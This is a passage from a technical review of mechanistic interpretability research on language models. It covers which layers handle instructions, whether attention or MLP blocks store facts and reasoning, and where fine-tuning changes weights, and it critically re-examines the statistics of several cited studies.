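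The drop shows when later layers stop depending on the vector at the key word, but the model may have started to carry out the instruction before then. It might already have looked up "orange" at the word "fruit", in which case the swap moved the answer rather than the request. Two prompts with different lists could show which one moved. If the supplying prompt had "fruit: lemon" and the receiving prompt had "fruit: orange", a patched answer of "lemon" would mean that the vector already held the answer.

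In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model forms a compact representation of an instruction that also works without the instruction's text. They used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The instructions included giving the opposite of an adjective and saying whether an animal can fly. They saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token, then gave the model only a filler token followed by the adjective or animal. They inserted the saved vector at the filler token, in one layer or in two.

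The effect was often strongest for particular pairs of early and middle layers. In the 1B base model, inserting the vectors in layers 4 and 8 raised the right answer's reciprocal rank by 0.17 on the flying task, while inserting a vector in a single layer never raised it by more than 0.08. The reciprocal rank is 1 for the model's top choice, 1/2 for its second and so on. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the vectors are superadditive, meaning that two together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

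This does not hold for every task. In the 1B model after supervised instruction tuning, layer 3 alone raised the reciprocal rank by 0.14 for opposites, as much as any pair. Reciprocal rank also favours pairs. If each layer alone lifts an answer from 100th to 20th place and the two together lift it to fifth, the gains are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.19, even though the answer is never the model's top choice. The paper reports a similar pattern for the raw token scores, which avoid this problem. But its significance test gives p-values near zero even when layer 3 is paired with itself and there is no second layer to interact with, so the test can't support the conclusion.

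In the 1B models, Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the attention heads on the strongest paths from the instruction's last token to the answer. Across three instructions, the heads in layers 0–3 were nearly the same, while those in later layers differed. They suggest that the shared early heads build a representation of the instruction, which then selects the later heads needed for the task.

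He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, by contrast, point to the last layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large set. For an instruction such as "Translate the sentence to French", they looked for features that became active when the instruction was present in any of six wordings. They then left out the instruction and added these features to the residual stream:

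$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i$$

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is its average strength when the instruction is present. Adding one feature was not enough, even if it was clearly about French, and adding 15 worked best. In Gemma-2-2B, adding features in the last layer, 25, made the model follow the instruction at least partly in 64% of cases, but fully in only about a quarter. Features from layer 24 made it follow the instruction at least partly in 33% of cases, and those from layers 21 to 23 produced repetitive or irrelevant text.

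Features in the last layer act almost directly on the choice of the next word. The second-ranked feature in that layer for the French instruction raises the scores of words such as "French" and "France", which helps to explain why some outputs announced a French translation without providing one. The steering experiments covered only the last five layers, so the results don't rule out a role for the first 21.

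The three studies therefore measure different things:

| Study | Intervention | What the layer means |
|---|---|---|
| Pola and Balasubramanian | Swap the key word's vector between two instructions | How long later layers still use the vector at that word |
| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | Insert the instruction's last vector where there is no instruction | Where a vector can partly replace the text of the instruction |
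| He, Zhao and colleagues | Add features linked to an instruction | Where an outside push changes the output most |

The results are compatible with a model processing an instruction in its early layers, carrying it out in the middle layers and still being easiest to steer in the last ones. They don't establish this sequence, because they come from different models and tasks. They also concern very simple instructions, and following a word limit through a long answer, as IFEval may require, could depend on other layers.

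### Information can be readable before it is usable

The multiple-choice results showed that a probe can find information at a position where patching has no effect. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, found a similar gap between layers. They tested models on who is meant to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). Qwen3-0.6B Instruct answered only 25% of the "promised" questions correctly, but a probe on its activations identified the right person 90% of the time.

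To find where the information affects the answer, they copied activations from a donor sentence in the same language and of the same type. They measured how often this corrected a wrong answer, and subtracted the rate for donors that the model had itself got wrong. The table gives the results for the "promised" type:

| Model | Layer where the probe worked best | Layer where patching worked best | Gain from patching |
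|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 7 | 9 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 18 | 18–20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, instruction-tuned | 16 | 26 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 17 | 27 | 0.19 |

In the two instruction-tuned models, patching worked best ten layers later than the probe did. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, Lu and colleagues also tried pushing the activations along the direction the probe had learned. This didn't correct any answers at any strength they tried, so the probe may have found a form of the information that the model does not use.

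The ten-layer gap is approximate. The benchmark has 48 sentences, half of them of the "promised" type. In Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, the probe did best at layer 16 over both types but at layer 19 on the "promised" type alone, which reduces the gap to seven layers. In the 14B model, the gain was already between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22, so the peak at layer 27 is not sharp. Lu and colleagues also started patching at the probe's best layer, so they could not have found an earlier peak.

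The probes in the smaller models may have relied partly on recognising verbs. Their accuracy on the "promised" type fell sharply when Lu and colleagues tested them on verbs missing from the training examples. The 14B model passed this test, so it is better evidence that a representation of who is leaving can appear several layers before the point where changing that information most affects the model's answer.

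## Comparing attention, MLP and single weight matrices

Causal tracing pointed to MLP blocks for recalling facts, while patching pointed mainly to attention heads for choosing a lettered answer. Both results fit a common view that MLP blocks store knowledge and attention blocks move information between positions. This view does not make clear where reasoning happens, and researchers have attributed it both to the attention block's output matrix and to the MLP blocks.

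### MLP blocks as key-value memories

The view of MLPs as storage owes much to Geva and colleagues (2021), who argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP block works like a lookup table. The argument rests on writing the block's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{mlp}(x) = \sum_j m_j(x)\, v_j, \qquad m_j(x) = \sigma(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

Here g and u are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices, and v is its column in the down matrix. The rows act as a key because they determine how strongly the neuron responds to x. The column is the value that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues studied an older design with a single matrix in place of the gate and up matrices. They found that keys responded to recognisable patterns in the text, and that values in the upper layers tended to raise the scores of tokens likely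 to follow those patterns. A neuron that responded to "Colosseum" and raised the score of "Rome" would store a fact this way.

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work among the sources for the common view. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that this view holds. An attention head multiplies whatever it moves by its V and O matrices, which together could also turn a vector for "Colosseum" into one for "Rome".

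Liu, Lu and colleagues (*In-Cell Learning*, 2026) tested whether attention and MLP blocks can each store new facts. They started from a version of Qwen3-1.7B compressed by rounding every weight to one of a few values, and they allowed only weight changes too small to alter the rounded values. They trained the model on text containing 291 real facts. Before training, it correctly answered 1.4% of 507 questions about those facts. After training, it answered 94.6% when all the matrices could change, 90.0% when only the MLPs could, and 79.8% when only attention could.

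Attention can therefore store most of these facts if they can't be stored elsewhere. Liu and colleagues report that, in a further test, the model could still combine two of the facts when they were stored in the MLPs, but not when they were stored in attention. These results concern new facts. Pre-training may have stored the old ones mainly in the MLPs, even if attention could have held them.

### Does the attention output matrix carry reasoning?

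Shao and Wu propose that the O matrix is "the single or at least the most important module" for reasoning. Their first evidence is that, in the reasoning models with 14 and 32 billion weights, the norm of the change in O's weights was at least twice that for any other matrix.

Matrix size cannot explain O's lead over the MLP matrices. In the 32B model, the O matrices together contain 1.7 billion weights, while the gate, up and down matrices contain about 9.1 billion each. If every weight had moved equally far, the norm for gate would have been 2.3 times that for O. The typical weight in O must therefore have moved at least 4.6 times as far as the typical one in gate. Size may explain much of O's lead over K and V, which have a fifth as many weights, but not its lead over Q, which is the same size as O.

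Shao and Wu also divided each weight's change by its original value. The distribution of results had two peaks for O and a single peak at zero for every other matrix. They limited the values to between −1 and 1 for the plots. If this moved values outside that range to its ends, the two peaks may just be another sign that many weights in O changed a lot.

A large change still need not be a useful one, so Shao and Wu transplanted matrices from a 1.5B reasoning model into Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model it came from. They tested the results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems:

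| Model | Problems solved | Average answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 (0.067) | 2,421 |
| Original with the reasoning model's O | 6 (0.200) | 5,418 |
| Original with the reasoning model's Q, K and V | 0 | 2,058 |
| Original with the reasoning model's MLPs | 0 | 15,532 |
| Reasoning model | 7 (0.233) | 11,892 |

The O transplant seems to provide nearly all of the reasoning model's advantage, but the test is too small to show this. If we treat the runs as independent, a rise from two problems to six gives p ≈ 0.25 on Fisher's exact test, so it could easily be chance. Comparing the models problem by problem would lower the p-value only to 0.125, even if the altered model solved both problems the original solved plus four more. The full reasoning model isn't clearly better than the original on this test either (p ≈ 0.15).

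The failure of the MLP transplant is also only weak evidence that the MLPs don't contribute to reasoning. This model's MLPs have about 17 times as many weights as its O matrices, so the transplant replaced most of the network and left the rest to work with unfamiliar inputs. The altered model repeated phrases about walking speeds instead of solving a problem about a walk. Because it could no longer write coherently, we can't tell from its output whether the new MLPs contain anything useful for reasoning.

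The O transplant did not notably improve the 7B model, though its answers still became longer. Shao and Wu suspect that the normalisation weights, which control the rescaling before each block, differed too much between the two larger models. Transplanting these weights together with O did not help either. Shao and Wu suggest that the remaining weights were then incompatible with the new normalisation.

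They therefore fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 14B counterpart on 1,000 worked solutions, updating only some of the weights in each run. All runs trained the normalisation weights and the two token matrices at the start and end of the model. Training failed to converge without the token matrices. MATH-500 contains 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions.

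| Model | Weights trained | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | None | 5 | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| | Token matrices | 6 | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| | Token matrices and O | 11 | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| | Token matrices, Q, K, V and O | 9 | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| | All | 11 | 90.6% | 59.1% |
| 14B | None | 4 | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| | Token matrices | 4 | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| | Token matrices and O | 8 | 84.8% | 48.5% |
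| | Token matrices, Q, K, V and O | 7 | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| | All | 8 | 87.2% | 53.0% |

This is better evidence than the transplant. In the 32B model, adding O to the set of weights being trained raised the MATH-500 score by 13.4 points, more than five times the standard error of about 2.4. O contains only 5% of the model's weights, so training it also takes few resources. But on GPQA Diamond, training O gave only a third of the full improvement, 3.5 of 10.6 points.

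The main weakness is that no run trained only the MLPs, or only Q, alongside the token matrices. The experiment shows that changing O is enough for the model to learn much of this mathematical ability, but changing another matrix might have worked just as well.

Shao and Wu also conjecture that the other matrices mainly support conversation. They zeroed one kind of matrix at a time in layers 5–30 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B. The model still replied sensibly without V or O, but produced nonsense without Q, K or any one of the MLP matrices.

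The attention formula suggests a different explanation. Setting either V or O to zero makes the whole attention block output zero, so the two tests are equivalent. Setting Q or K to zero makes all the match scores equal, so every head attends equally to all earlier positions and adds their average to the residual stream. This evidently does more harm than adding nothing. The test shows that the model can still hold a conversation without any attention output in 26 layers, but not that O has a different role from the rest of the attention block.

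The one difference between V and O was that replies stayed sensible when Shao and Wu filled O with random numbers instead of zeros, but went off topic when they did the same to V. They based these ratings on a single conversation, though they saw similar patterns in others.

### Reasoning attention with the original MLPs

If reasoning ability were located in attention, a reasoning model should still reason after its MLPs are replaced with those of the original model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, on the 7B pair for which the O transplant had failed. Their hybrid took its MLP weights from the original model and everything else, including all the attention matrices and the normalisation weights, from the reasoning model.

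The hybrid showed "little sign of reasoning", with accuracy and answer length only slightly above those of the original model. Hu and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on it. Shao and Wu suspected that incompatible weights caused their own transplant to fail. If they also caused the hybrid's failure, the conflict must involve the MLPs, since these were the only weights left from the original model.

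Hu and colleagues also measured how often each model's top next token differed from the reasoning model's. They used text that the 7B reasoning model had written:

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% |
| Hybrid | 28.5% |
| Hybrid with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| Hybrid with the densest adapter | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with retrained MLPs | 8.5% |

The reasoning model's attention, normalisation and token weights reduced the difference by about 11 points, and retraining the MLPs reduced it by another 20. These shares might have been different if Hu and colleagues had changed the MLPs first.

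The adapters in the table are small networks that run beside the original MLPs and learn to supply what is missing. If h′ is the residual stream after the attention block, the output of the layer becomes

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{original}}(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where T is the adapter. Each adapter has 8,192 features per layer in the 7B model, but training keeps most of them inactive. The average number of active features per token was 0.1 in the sparsest adapter and 10 in the densest. With adapters, the hybrids wrote long solutions again, and the 32B version nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy. What the hybrid lacked was therefore a fairly small change in what the MLPs compute.

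This doesn't mean that the MLPs carry reasoning on their own. Shao and Wu also tried the opposite combination in their 1.5B model, pairing the reasoning model's MLPs with the original attention, and it failed completely. Fine-tuning changes attention and the MLPs together, so a failed transplant may only mean that the new version of one works badly with the old version of the other.

Hu and colleagues also showed that answer length is partly separate from accuracy. A language model classified about 9% of the 7B adapter's features as related to reasoning behaviour, such as writing "Wait" before checking a step. Removing these features shortened the average answer from 7,216 tokens to about 2,800, but average accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.3%. The longer answers from Shao and Wu's 7B transplant are therefore little evidence that the transplant transferred reasoning ability.

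### Deleting the strongest directions in each matrix

Transplants require two versions of a model, whereas Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared matrices by damaging a single model. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part measures how much of the input lies along the direction v and produces an output along the direction u. The singular value σ sets the strength of the part. Shihab and colleagues deleted the strongest 1% of the parts in layers 16–24 of Llama-3.1-8B, which they had chosen from the weights alone before running any benchmarks. They treated Q and K as one pair and V and O as another, and decomposed these matrices separately for each head. The table shows how many points the model lost on five benchmarks:

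| Matrices edited | GSM8K | ARC Challenge | DROP | BBH | MMLU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and K | 25.8 | 18.6 | 24.1 | 15.2 | 13.8 | 19.5 |
| V and O | 14.7 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| MLP | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 15.3 |
| Q, K, V and O | 29.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 17.1 | 23.1 |
| All seven | 32.4 | 26.0 | 28.7 | 24.9 | 25.1 | 27.4 |
| Matched random edit | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

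DROP questions require finding and combining details in a passage, and BBH contains varied reasoning tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning for MMLU.

The strongest 1% accounts for 37.6% of the sum of the squared singular values in this model, so deleting it is a much larger edit than the percentage suggests. The random edit controls for this by subtracting parts with the same singular values but random directions. Its result shows that most of the damage depends on which directions the edit removes. Deleting the same number of the weakest parts lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

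The ranking of the matrices is much less certain, because Shihab and colleagues matched the size of the edits within each group but not between groups. Rounding makes the comparison more uneven. The rule deletes two of the 128 parts in a head (1.6%) and 41 of the 4,096 parts in an MLP matrix (1.0%). In each layer, it deletes 80 parts from Q and K together, 80 from V and O together, and 123 from the MLP.

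The ranking also changes between tasks. Editing Q and K did the most damage on GSM8K, ARC Challenge and DROP, but editing the MLP did more on BBH and MMLU. Shihab and colleagues conclude that their data do not show Q and K to be the most important. Elsewhere, the paper gives a mean loss of 22.8 points for what appears to be the same edit to Q and K. This 3.3-point discrepancy is nearly as large as the difference between the Q and K edit and the MLP edit.

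We also can't treat these losses as each component's share of an ability. The separate losses for Q and K, V and O, and the MLP add up to 46.4 points, but editing all of them together caused a loss of only 27.4 points. Some of the edits must have caused errors on the same questions.

The errors after editing Q and K fit the idea that attention moves information. In a sample of 400 problems, the share of the heads' attention on relevant words and numbers fell by 18 points. Errors in which the model assigned a value to the wrong person or quantity rose by 21 points. The edit also lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on a test of keeping track of people and numbers through a long text. The IFEval score fell by only 3.5 points, which is some evidence that instruction following depends less on the edited directions. The damage therefore extends beyond mathematics and seems to affect tasks that require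 finding the right item in the prompt.

### Training only some of the matrices

In fine-tuning experiments, the experimenter chooses which matrices can learn. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained LoRA adapters on the Q, K and V matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then disabled the attention and MLP blocks one at a time and measured how much the probability of the fine-tuned model's top token changed. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention for 41.6%, even though the adapters were only on attention matrices. The split was almost the same on every dataset.

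Zuo and colleagues call this MLP dominance, but the MLPs had no adapters, so they could not have learned anything in this experiment. They could only process the changed signals from attention. The split also reveals little about fine-tuning, because the MLP share was already between 56% and 60% in the model without adapters. The split mainly reflects how much this model depends on its MLPs for any prediction.

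A second experiment better isolated the adapters' effect. Zuo and colleagues ran the model with the adapters turned off, saved each block's output, and inserted these outputs one at a time into a run with the adapters on. The MLP share rose to 62–64%. This suggests that much of the adapters' effect passes through the MLPs, even though the trained weights are in attention. Within attention, turning off the V adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect, and turning off the Q or K adapters accounted for about 27% each. This experiment had no adapters on O, so it can't test Shao and Wu's proposal.

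Peng and colleagues trained the MLPs directly. They taught models mathematical theorems through explicit statements of when each one applies and how its terms match the objects in a problem. In one version, LoRA could change all the layers' matrices, and in the other only those of the MLPs. Averaging the published scores over six mathematics benchmarks gives:

| Model | Before training | All matrices trained | Only MLPs trained |
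|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.7 | 42.2 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.4 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30.6 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Peng and colleagues found that training only the MLPs worked as well as training the whole model. On geometry problems with diagrams, it worked slightly better in all three vision-language models they tested. They suggest that the model stores mathematical rules mainly in its MLPs.

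This conclusion has the same weakness as Shao and Wu's, but in reverse. Peng and colleagues never trained attention alone, so they can't show that it would have done worse. Shao and Wu's run with O shows that training attention weights can also produce large gains in mathematics, though with different models and training data. Most likely, either kind of block can learn enough to improve mathematical performance. As with edits to facts, a gain from training one kind of block is poor evidence that the ability was there before.

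### How the unit of comparison can reverse the ranking

Liu and colleagues trained attention and MLPs separately on the same material, so their experiment allows a direct comparison. They taught Qwen3-1.7B invented facts, using LoRA-style changes of rank 64 in either kind of block. The model recalled 43.7% of the facts after MLP training and 25.3% after attention training. They also estimated how many bits of information the model had learned. The published figures give the following comparison:

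| Bits learned | MLP | Attention | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all blocks together | 5,190 | 3,010 | MLP, by 73% |
| Per weight matrix | 62 | 27 | MLP, by about 130% |
| Per million weights in those matrices | 4.9 | 8.5 | Attention, by 74% |
| Per million trained numbers | 118 | 117 | Neither |
| Per point of perplexity lost on other text | 594 | 705 | Attention, by 19% |

All five rows describe the same two training runs. The MLPs learned more in total, and also more per matrix, because each layer has three MLP matrices and four attention matrices. But the MLP matrices contain three times as many weights, so attention learned more per weight.

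That lead disappears when measured per trained number, because LoRA's trained numbers don't grow in proportion to a matrix's size. A matrix of size a × b has ab weights, but a LoRA change of rank r has only r(a + b) trained numbers. In this model, a gate matrix has 12.6 million weights and a Q matrix has 4.2 million. At rank 64, the gate matrix gets 524,000 trained numbers and the Q matrix gets 262,000, so the gate matrix is three times as large but gets only twice as many. Using the same rank everywhere therefore gives smaller matrices more capacity to learn per weight.

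Liu and colleagues regard attention's advantage per weight as an artefact, and they are right when the question is where to put adapters. For a fixed number of trained parameters, adapting attention instead of MLPs gains almost nothing. The choice of matrices within the MLP mattered more. Adapters on the gate and up matrices together learned 130 bits per million trained parameters, while adapters on the down matrix alone learned 72. ROME, by contrast, edits facts through the down matrix. Liu and colleagues suggest that the best place to change an existing fact may differ from the best place to add a new one.

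Small differences in these figures mean little. In other runs with rank 64 on all matrices, recall averaged 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points between random seeds. The near-tie of 118 to 117 and attention's 19% lead in the last row may therefore be partly due to chance.

The unit of comparison matters just as much when researchers remove parts. In the experiment by He and colleagues, removing eight MLP blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct lowered its GSM8K score by four times as many points as removing eight attention blocks. But each MLP block has 4.2 times as many weights as an attention block, so the damage per weight was almost equal. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the score without the MLP blocks was already zero and could not fall further.

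Zuo and colleagues found that the MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the effect, but the MLPs in Qwen2.5-0.5B have about seven times as many weights as attention. Attention therefore had about five times as much effect per weight.

Some disagreements between studies remain whether effects are compared per block or per weight. Shihab and colleagues' edits did more damage in attention than in the MLPs, with mean losses of 23.1 and 15.3 points, so attention had the larger effect by both measures. They deleted only the strongest directions within each matrix, whereas He and colleagues deleted whole blocks. If much of a block's effect comes from many weak directions, deleting only the strongest ones would underestimate the block's importance.

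Damage per weight is useful for deciding which blocks to delete to save memory, because memory use depends on the number of weights. Total damage is what matters for predicting the effect of a whole block failing, however many weights it has. Neither measure shows whether a capability is specific to attention or to the MLPs. Determining that requires comparing the damage across tasks within each kind of block, using edits of the same size.

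## Where fine-tuning changes weights and activations

Several studies have tested whether a new ability is located in the layers that fine-tuning changes most. They exchanged layers between the original and fine-tuned models, trained only some layers, or compared how much each layer changed with its effect on the answer. Most found that the changes are largest near the output, but that training only those layers works poorly.

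### Four measures of change

The most direct measure is the norm of the weight difference. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, calculate it for layer ℓ from the four attention matrices:

$$\Delta W^{(\ell)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \{Q,K,V,O\}} \lVert W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F^2}$$

If the norms for Q, K, V and O are 3, 1, 1 and 5, the layer's total is √(3² + 1² + 1² + 5²) = 6. This total omits the MLP matrices, which usually hold most of a layer's weights. Shao and Wu found that O changed most in two reasoning models, but such a total would not show this.

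Other measures compare the activations that the two versions produce for the same texts. Cosine similarity measures whether the activations h for text i point in the same direction, averaged over N texts:

$$\cos^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h_{\text{base},i} \cdot h_{\text{tuned},i}}{\lVert h_{\text{base},i}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{tuned},i}\rVert}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead measures whether the texts keep the same relations to each other. For each version, the researcher puts the activations for all the texts into the rows of a matrix H and computes K = HHᵀ, a table of how similar each pair of texts is. After centring both tables, which removes the effect of the average activation, the researcher compares them:

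$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{base}} \tilde K_{\text{tuned}})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{base}}^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_{\text{tuned}}^2)}}$$

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so identical tables give 1. Suppose three texts have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and fine-tuning rotates them all by 90 degrees to (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1). The cosine similarity between each text's old and new activations is then 0, but CKA is still 1 because the activations keep the same positions relative to each other.

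Attention patterns consist of probabilities, so they need a different measure. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over all positions t in all texts:

$$\Delta A_{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\sum_{s \le t} a^{\text{base}}_{t,s} \log \frac{a^{\text{base}}_{t,s}}{a^{\text{tuned}}_{t,s}}\right]$$

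If a head gave 80% of its attention to one token and 20% to another, and now gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19. It is 0 if the head's attention has not changed.

Fine-tuning the weights of one layer can also change activations in later layers, because the residual stream carries that layer's changed output forward. For example, if fine-tuning changes only layer 5, the activations and attention patterns at layer 30 can still differ from those of the original model.

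### The largest changes come near the output

Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They chose tuned versions with only supervised instruction tuning, so that preference tuning could not affect the results. In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. That is still high, which means that instruction tuning preserved most of the relations between texts even in the layer it affected most. The average activation also moved much further in the last few layers than before them, but activations are larger there, so the distance would have grown somewhat even if the relative change had stayed the same.

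The researchers did their own fine-tuning on a separate dataset to measure weight changes. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, began to rise after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. Weight change and cosine similarity had a correlation of −0.79 across this model's layers. Any two quantities that change steadily with depth will be correlated, so this does not show that the weight changes in a layer caused the drop in similarity there.

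Zhao and colleagues suggest that late layers change most because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back through the model. The gradients that Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured in *Where to Adapt Matters* do not fit this explanation. In two small Llama models, gradients were generally largest in the shallow layers, decreased with depth and rose again only at the end. Large gradients also do not necessarily produce large weight changes, because AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which largely cancels differences in gradient size.

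Li and colleagues also found that CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers in four models they had fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. By contrast, the layers where attention patterns changed most depended on the task and the model. The size of the change also varied widely, with an average divergence of about 7–10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0–1 in Llama-2-7B.

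The measured change in activations also depends on the input text. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B. For each text, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar last-token activations in each version, then counted how many texts appeared in both lists. The lists overlapped well at all depths for web text, but much less in the later layers for instructions from IFEval. This may be because the two versions are about to produce different text. Both predict a continuation after an ordinary web page, but only the tuned version has learned to begin an answer after an instruction. If so, much of the change in the later layers concerns how the model responds to requests, and a comparison on web text alone would miss it.

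In *Layer by Layer*, Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024) grouped the layers of Llama 2 7B by how instruction tuning changed them. They fine-tuned one model on more than 60 language tasks together and a separate specialist model on each task, then used CKA to compare the multi-task model with the specialists layer by layer. In layers 1–9, the multi-task model was often less similar to the specialists than the base model was, which they took as a sign of general representations shared between tasks. Similarity rose sharply in layers 10–15 and remained fairly high in layers 16–32. They called these groups shared, transition and refinement layers. However, they could not identify the transition layers on seven kinds of task that the multi-task model had not seen in training, so the grouping may only describe how the model handles familiar tasks. They also tested only Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned with small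 LoRA adapters.

Which layers fine-tuning changes most may be partly predictable in advance. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues used CKA to find where a model's representations shift most from one layer to the next. Fine-tuning also affected these layers most, which suggests that the pattern of change depends on the base model as well as the new task.

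### Exchanging layers and training the middle

Zhao, Gong and colleagues tested whether the late changes matter by replacing a fifth of the layers in one version of a model with the corresponding layers from the other. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001 and replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, while replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They found the same inverted U, with accuracy highest when middle layers were replaced, across datasets and models, and suggest that the middle layers absorb new knowledge without losing the old.

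These effects are too small to support that interpretation. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so a score of 65% has a standard error of about 0.004, larger than any of the three differences. Even in a question-by-question comparison, a gain of 0.003, or about 42 questions, would exceed two standard errors only if fewer than about 440 answers had changed between right and wrong. It is safer to conclude that the two versions' layers are nearly interchangeable for MMLU. Layer swaps would be more informative on a benchmark where instruction tuning makes a large difference.

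Their training experiment had larger effects. They divided each model into five segments of equal depth and trained LoRA adapters in some of them, aiming to keep the number of trained parameters nearly constant. The table shows the GSM8K scores they report, with depth measured from the input:

| Model | All layers | Best middle segments | Poor end segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | | 0.135 (last fifth) |
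| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (20–40% depth) | |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (20–80% depth) | 0.22 (first fifth) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (20–60% depth) | 0.25 (first fifth) |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which gives each difference a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 9.5-point gain in the 7B model is more than five times as large, so it is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The 3-point gains in the two larger models are less than two standard errors, and picking the best of several combinations of segments further biases the comparison towards the middle. The larger models also scored no higher than the 7B model with its best segment, which is odd for a mathematics test and suggests that something other than mathematical ability, such as the training settings or answer format, was limiting the scores.

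The best segment in the 7B model is the second fifth from the input by the paper's own numbering, although the paper calls it "upper-middle". The best segment in OLMo2-13B was also in the first half of the model. With that model divided into ten segments and tested on recognising toxic text, accuracy rose from 0.450 in the first segment to 0.477 in the fifth, then fell to 0.382 in the last. The eighth segment, which covers 70–80% depth, scored 0.422, worse than the first, although Zhao and colleagues describe the whole range from 20% to 80% as suitable for training.

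So the weights changed most near the output, but training worked best elsewhere. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger set of experiments, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They produced 1,070 models by fine-tuning 12 base models on ten datasets, including mathematics, code and general instructions. Weight changes grew towards the output, but the amount of change in a layer correlated most strongly with the gain in benchmark accuracy at about 60% of the depth. This doesn't prove that the middle layers caused the gains. Data that suits a model well might improve its scores and also change its middle layers more, even if the improvement came from other layers.

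Late layers may change so much partly because fine-tuning can make many small adjustments to wording and format there. A late layer also has fewer layers after it to build on a change. All the layers after layer 10 can use new information added there, but a change in the last layer can only adjust a result that the rest of the model has already computed.

### Change compared with causal importance

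Li and colleagues compared the layers that fine-tuning changes with the layers that the fine-tuned model depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks, with two datasets per task. They then used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching, to look for the important parts of each fine-tuned model.

Because every part adds its output to the residual stream, each earlier part u makes a separate contribution, called an edge, to the input of a later part v. Patching every edge separately would take a run for each one, so the method estimates their effects from gradients:

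1. Run the model on a normal prompt x and on a corrupted prompt x′ that lacks the key information. For the film review "a sometimes tedious film", a placeholder replaces "tedious".
2. For each edge, record the difference Δa between the two runs in what u contributes to v.
3. On the normal prompt, calculate how sensitive the score 𝓛 is to the input of v. Here 𝓛 is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
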